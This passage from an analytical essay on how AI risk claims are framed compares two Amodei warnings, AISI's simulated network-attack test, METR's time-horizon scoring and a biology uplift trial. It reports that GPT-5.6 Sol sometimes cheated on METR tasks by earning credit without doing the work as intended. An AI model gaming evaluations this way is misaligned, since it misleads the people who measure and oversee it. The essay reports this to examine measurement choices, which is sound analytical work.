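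Barkett mostly avoids this problem in his study of Altman's and Amodei's essays. He says he is asking how outsiders could contest the companies' visions, not whether the predictions are accurate. But he also calls Amodei's essay a "simulation of scientific rigor", which implies that the rigour isn't real. A biologist would have to check the essay's claims about medicine to show that the rigour is missing.

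### The same warning on different evidence

Mint (2026) compared two warnings by Dario Amodei. In 2019, as OpenAI's research director, he said the world needed time to prepare for GPT-2. In April 2026, as head of Anthropic, he said Mythos Preview was too powerful to make widely available yet. A researcher coding the two statements with Entman's definition of a frame would record the same problem, cause and remedy for both.

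The second warning may not deserve the same reception as the first. Mint notes that far more powerful models followed GPT-2 without disaster, but still concludes that Amodei might be right this time, partly because of the severity of the flaws.

There was also evidence from outside the industry. AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack, and the model completed every step in three of ten attempts. In 2019, OpenAI mainly had samples of fluent text and a list of ways people might misuse them.

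With only ten attempts, three successes are reasonably consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming each attempt had the same chance. A simulation may also be easier than a real network, where a failed attempt might alert the staff. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and at a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

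| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | The model writes fairly coherent paragraphs | The model completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Repeat the test |
| Inferred | People would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam | Attackers could use it to break into real networks | Run more realistic tests and collect records of misuse |
| Judged | A delay is worth the cost to other researchers | A head start for defenders is worth more than general access | Argue about who gains and who loses |
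| Decided | Publish smaller versions first | Admit only selected organisations | Propose another option that would do as much good at less cost |

The two warnings sound alike because people heard mainly about the judgement and the decision, which were similar, and less about the measurements, which were very different. Someone who says "it can hack a network, so they had to withhold it" goes straight from the measurement to the decision. But a supporter of open weights could accept AISI's result and conclude that every defender should have the model. Discourse analysts are good at spotting such jumps, and can do so without taking a position on what the model can do.

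### Choices inside the measurements

Testers also make choices before they have a number to report. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model sometimes cheated by earning credit for a task without doing the work as intended. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours under a third scoring method.

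The range is so wide because a model's success rate may fall only slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose the success rate drops by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. If a more generous scoring rule adds 20 points on the long tasks, the rate will drop to 50% two doublings later, making the time horizon four times as long. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than four doublings. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher figures are very rough under any scoring rule.

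The lowest estimate is the most useful to an employer who wants to know how much work the model can do without cheating. Someone who fears that models will get round their safeguards has more reason to look at the highest, since cheating is the behaviour they are worried about. But finding a shortcut in a test doesn't show that the model could do a real 270-hour job. A law that applied to models with a time horizon above 100 hours would cover GPT-5.6 Sol on the highest estimate but not on the other two, so whether OpenAI had any duties under that law would depend on the scoring rule.

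A trial in biology raises a similar problem, although nobody disputes how to count its results. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups and asked them to complete a core sequence of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the sequence (about four of 77 people), compared with 6.6% in the other group (about five of 76).

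One person could report that the models gave no uplift, meaning no extra help, because the AI group did slightly worse. Another could report that the trial did not rule uplift out, because there were only nine successes, too few to show much. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 640 people, roughly four times as many as took part.

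The two phrases also suit different views about the burden of proof. Someone who treats open release as the default will take "no uplift" as permission, while someone who wants proof of safety first will point out that the trial hasn't provided it. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but a government would still have to decide which side should have to prove its case in the meantime. And since the novices used models from mid-2025, even a precise result would be weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

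The researchers also chose to give the comparison group internet access, so they measured marginal risk relative to ordinary web search. If they had given it an older open-weight model instead, they would have measured what newer models add to a tool that people can already download. That comparison might well show a smaller difference, even if the newer models were just as capable.

### Who should answer which question

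These examples suggest a division of labour between people who test models, people who study the debate, and people with the authority to decide.

| Question | Who should answer it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model complete the attack? | Testers | Repeated attempts under published conditions |
| Would it work against a real network? | Testers, with people who defend such networks | Realistic trials and reports of actual incidents |
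| What baseline does a claim about marginal risk assume? | Discourse analysts, with help from testers | The definitions used in competing reports |
| Why is a legal threshold where it is, and what does it leave out? | Discourse analysts | Earlier drafts, consultation responses and interviews |
| Who does a proposal expect to prove their case? | Discourse analysts | The wording of the proposal and of its alternatives |
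| Who ought to have to prove it, and how much risk is acceptable? | Legislators, answerable to voters | The other answers, and a public argument about the costs of each mistake |

Discourse analysis and technical testing overlap somewhat. Someone has to choose which tests to pay for, and a government that tests whether models can hack networks may never test whether a simple program wrongly rejects tenants. Discourse analysts can point out a harm that nobody is measuring, but they can't say how common it is until someone measures it. They also need technical help to notice some choices. A reader who doesn't know how METR calculates a time horizon, for example, would probably overlook the choice of how to score cheating.

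Suppose legislators are drafting a rule on publishing the weights of models that might help with dangerous biology. One draft lets a developer publish unless testers have "demonstrated uplift". Another requires the developer to rule out a 50% relative increase in novices' completion rate, for example from 6% to 9%. If a trial of the model neither demonstrated uplift nor ruled out an increase that large, the first draft would allow publication and the second would forbid it. Testers can estimate how large a trial would meet either standard, and a discourse analyst can show that the drafts differ mainly in who has to prove what. Legislators still have to weigh the risk of wrongly delaying publication against the risk of wrongly allowing it. They can lift a restriction after a larger trial, but nobody can recall published weights.
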